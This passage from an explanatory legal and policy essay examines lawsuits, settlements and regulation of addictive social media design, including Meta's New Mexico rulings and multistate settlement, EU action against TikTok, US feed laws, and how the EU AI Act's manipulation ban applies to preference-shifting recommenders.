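Goldman's objection is strongest for recommendations, where the design consists of choosing content. Calvert (2026) reports in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* that the jury instructions barred jurors from holding a company liable for recommending third-party content to Kaley. The verdict therefore covers the features around a recommender more clearly than the recommender itself.

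Calvert also cites broader objections from the columnist David French, who argues that a social media site delivers speech and not a drug, and the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that novels and television series also use cliffhangers to keep their audience. One reply is that the jury had to find negligence that harmed Kaley, not just a successful attempt to hold attention. But "addictive" is a vague word, and the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* makes a sensible case for a stricter test. Plaintiffs would have to name the particular feature at fault, show that the company could have foreseen the danger and reasonably prevented it, and prove that the feature caused their injury.

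### New Mexico and the state settlement

States can sue over harm to the public as a whole, which reduces the need to trace one person's illness to one product. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a public nuisance claim. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. The comparison suits a harm that accumulates, because a factory's smoke can damage a town's health even if nobody can say which day's smoke made a particular person ill.

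On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and required Meta to show warnings and hide like counts. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, because restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that also use them. The order set no deadline for the safety measures, and Meta said it would appeal.

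It is also unclear which features Biedscheid should have restricted. The psychologist Sonia Livingstone told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each feature on its own will be weaker, because the combination is what matters for children. If she is right, a court that demands proof of harm from each feature separately could miss most of the harm.

A larger trial began in Oakland, California, that August. A coalition of states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. The trial ended on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify, when Meta settled with 47 states (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day.

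Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reports that the states will receive between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. Any amount above $12.1 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube matching the restrictions and payments. Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely that was, since neither company was part of the case.

EPIC, an American privacy group, lists the main changes for users under 18. By default, they have a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can raise, and the apps are blocked overnight. Teenagers can turn off autoplay and switch to a chronological feed, and parents can make either setting the default. But infinite scroll and the personalised feed remain, and one critic quoted by Techopedia says the states "put a meter on the machine" without changing the machine. Time limits reduced use in the 2020 phone experiment, but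 the participants were adults who had set their own limits.

The settlement sets no precedent on whether the design was unlawful. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that individuals and schools can still sue.

### Rules on addictive design

Regulators can act even if no injured person sues. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing. A platform can therefore break the law by managing such a risk badly, even if nobody can prove that it made a particular user ill.

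The European Commission has used this approach against TikTok. In 2024 TikTok promised to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission made that promise legally binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the Digital Services Act. It suggested turning off infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

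The planned Digital Fairness Act would extend EU consumer law to addictive design, including on services too small for the DSA's strictest rules. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties yet.

Some American states regulate recommendations directly. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors whose parents have not consented. The term broadly means feeds selected using information about the user. A chronological feed of followed accounts is generally allowed.

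- **New York:** The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025.
- **California:** The law initially covers users whom a platform knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027 it is due to require platforms to check users' ages. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked its rule on like counts, finding that it regulated the content of platforms' speech.

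These laws come closer to the mechanism behind second-order effects than the K.G.M. verdict does. Kalra's experiment in India suggests they could reduce use, since showing people random posts cut their time on the platform by 35%. But a chronological feed is not always safer. The 2020 election experiments found that it showed people more untrustworthy content.

### Does the EU AI Act cover gradual change?

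Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. The act's definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, has several conditions, and all of them must be met:

| Condition | Ana's growing taste for prank clips |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, because she can see each clip and none is misleading |
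| The aim or the effect is to materially distort behaviour | Possible, since an effect is enough |
| It appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, because she knows what she is choosing |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Met if the comparison is with her old tastes, but not if it is with her current ones |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Unlikely for a change of taste, more plausible for an addiction |

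The wording fits a first-order effect, in which a trick distorts one decision, much better than it fits a second-order effect. If Ana's preferences have changed, she can make a fully informed decision that she would have rejected before.

In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) criticised an earlier draft of the Act for covering only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. They wanted it to take account of preference change and of individual psychological differences that a system can exploit. They also argued that harm should include lost time and interference with a person's right to form opinions free of manipulation.

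The final act addresses some of these criticisms. The ban now includes manipulative and deceptive techniques, covers effects as well as aims, and is no longer limited to physical and psychological harm. Recital 29, which helps to interpret the ban, includes harms that accumulate over time. But the act still does not mention preference change, and its list of vulnerabilities covers only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation, which leaves out traits such as unusual impulsiveness.

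The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret the ban fairly broadly. They accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, so the ban could cover a recommender like the one that learned to show left-wing users right-wing posts. But they treat personalised recommendations as legitimate if these are based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences and controls. That exception is hard to apply when the system has shaped those preferences.

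Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities, fits cases involving children better. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. The guidelines' examples include a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. The provision might also cover a video feed that had the same effect on children. For most adults, though, Article 5 probably does not cover a slow change in preferences unless the system also deceives or manipulates them.

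### Why addiction gets more attention than polarisation

Nearly all the lawsuits and new rules described here concern compulsive use, although no experiment has randomly changed a ranking algorithm to test whether it causes a diagnosable addiction. Researchers have run several such experiments on polarisation and usually found small effects or none.

One reason is that addiction has identifiable victims. Kaley could describe her injuries to a jury, whereas a voter whose opinion of the other party had fallen by two degrees would have no obvious damages to claim. Also, many of the plaintiffs are children, whom legislators are more willing to protect from their own choices.

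Courts can also address addiction without judging anyone's opinions, for example by limiting autoplay or hours of use. To reduce polarisation, a court might have to decide which political posts are too hostile, which would raise severe First Amendment problems. Section 230 would probably also block a claim that a feed had made someone hostile, because the claim would depend on what the posts said.

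In a separate New Mexico case that came closer to the subject, a judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Meta was held liable for misleading users, not for making them more hostile. It has said it will appeal.

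EU law covers polarisation more clearly, because the systemic risks in the Digital Services Act include harm to civic discourse and elections. In December 2024, after the first round of Romania's presidential election, the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks. It focused on risks such as outsiders coordinating to manipulate the recommender, which is different from a feed gradually polarising its users by itself.

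The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. This does not require regulators to judge any political post, but it may do little to reverse opinions that have already shifted. In the experiment on X, the opinions of people who switched to the chronological feed did not shift back.
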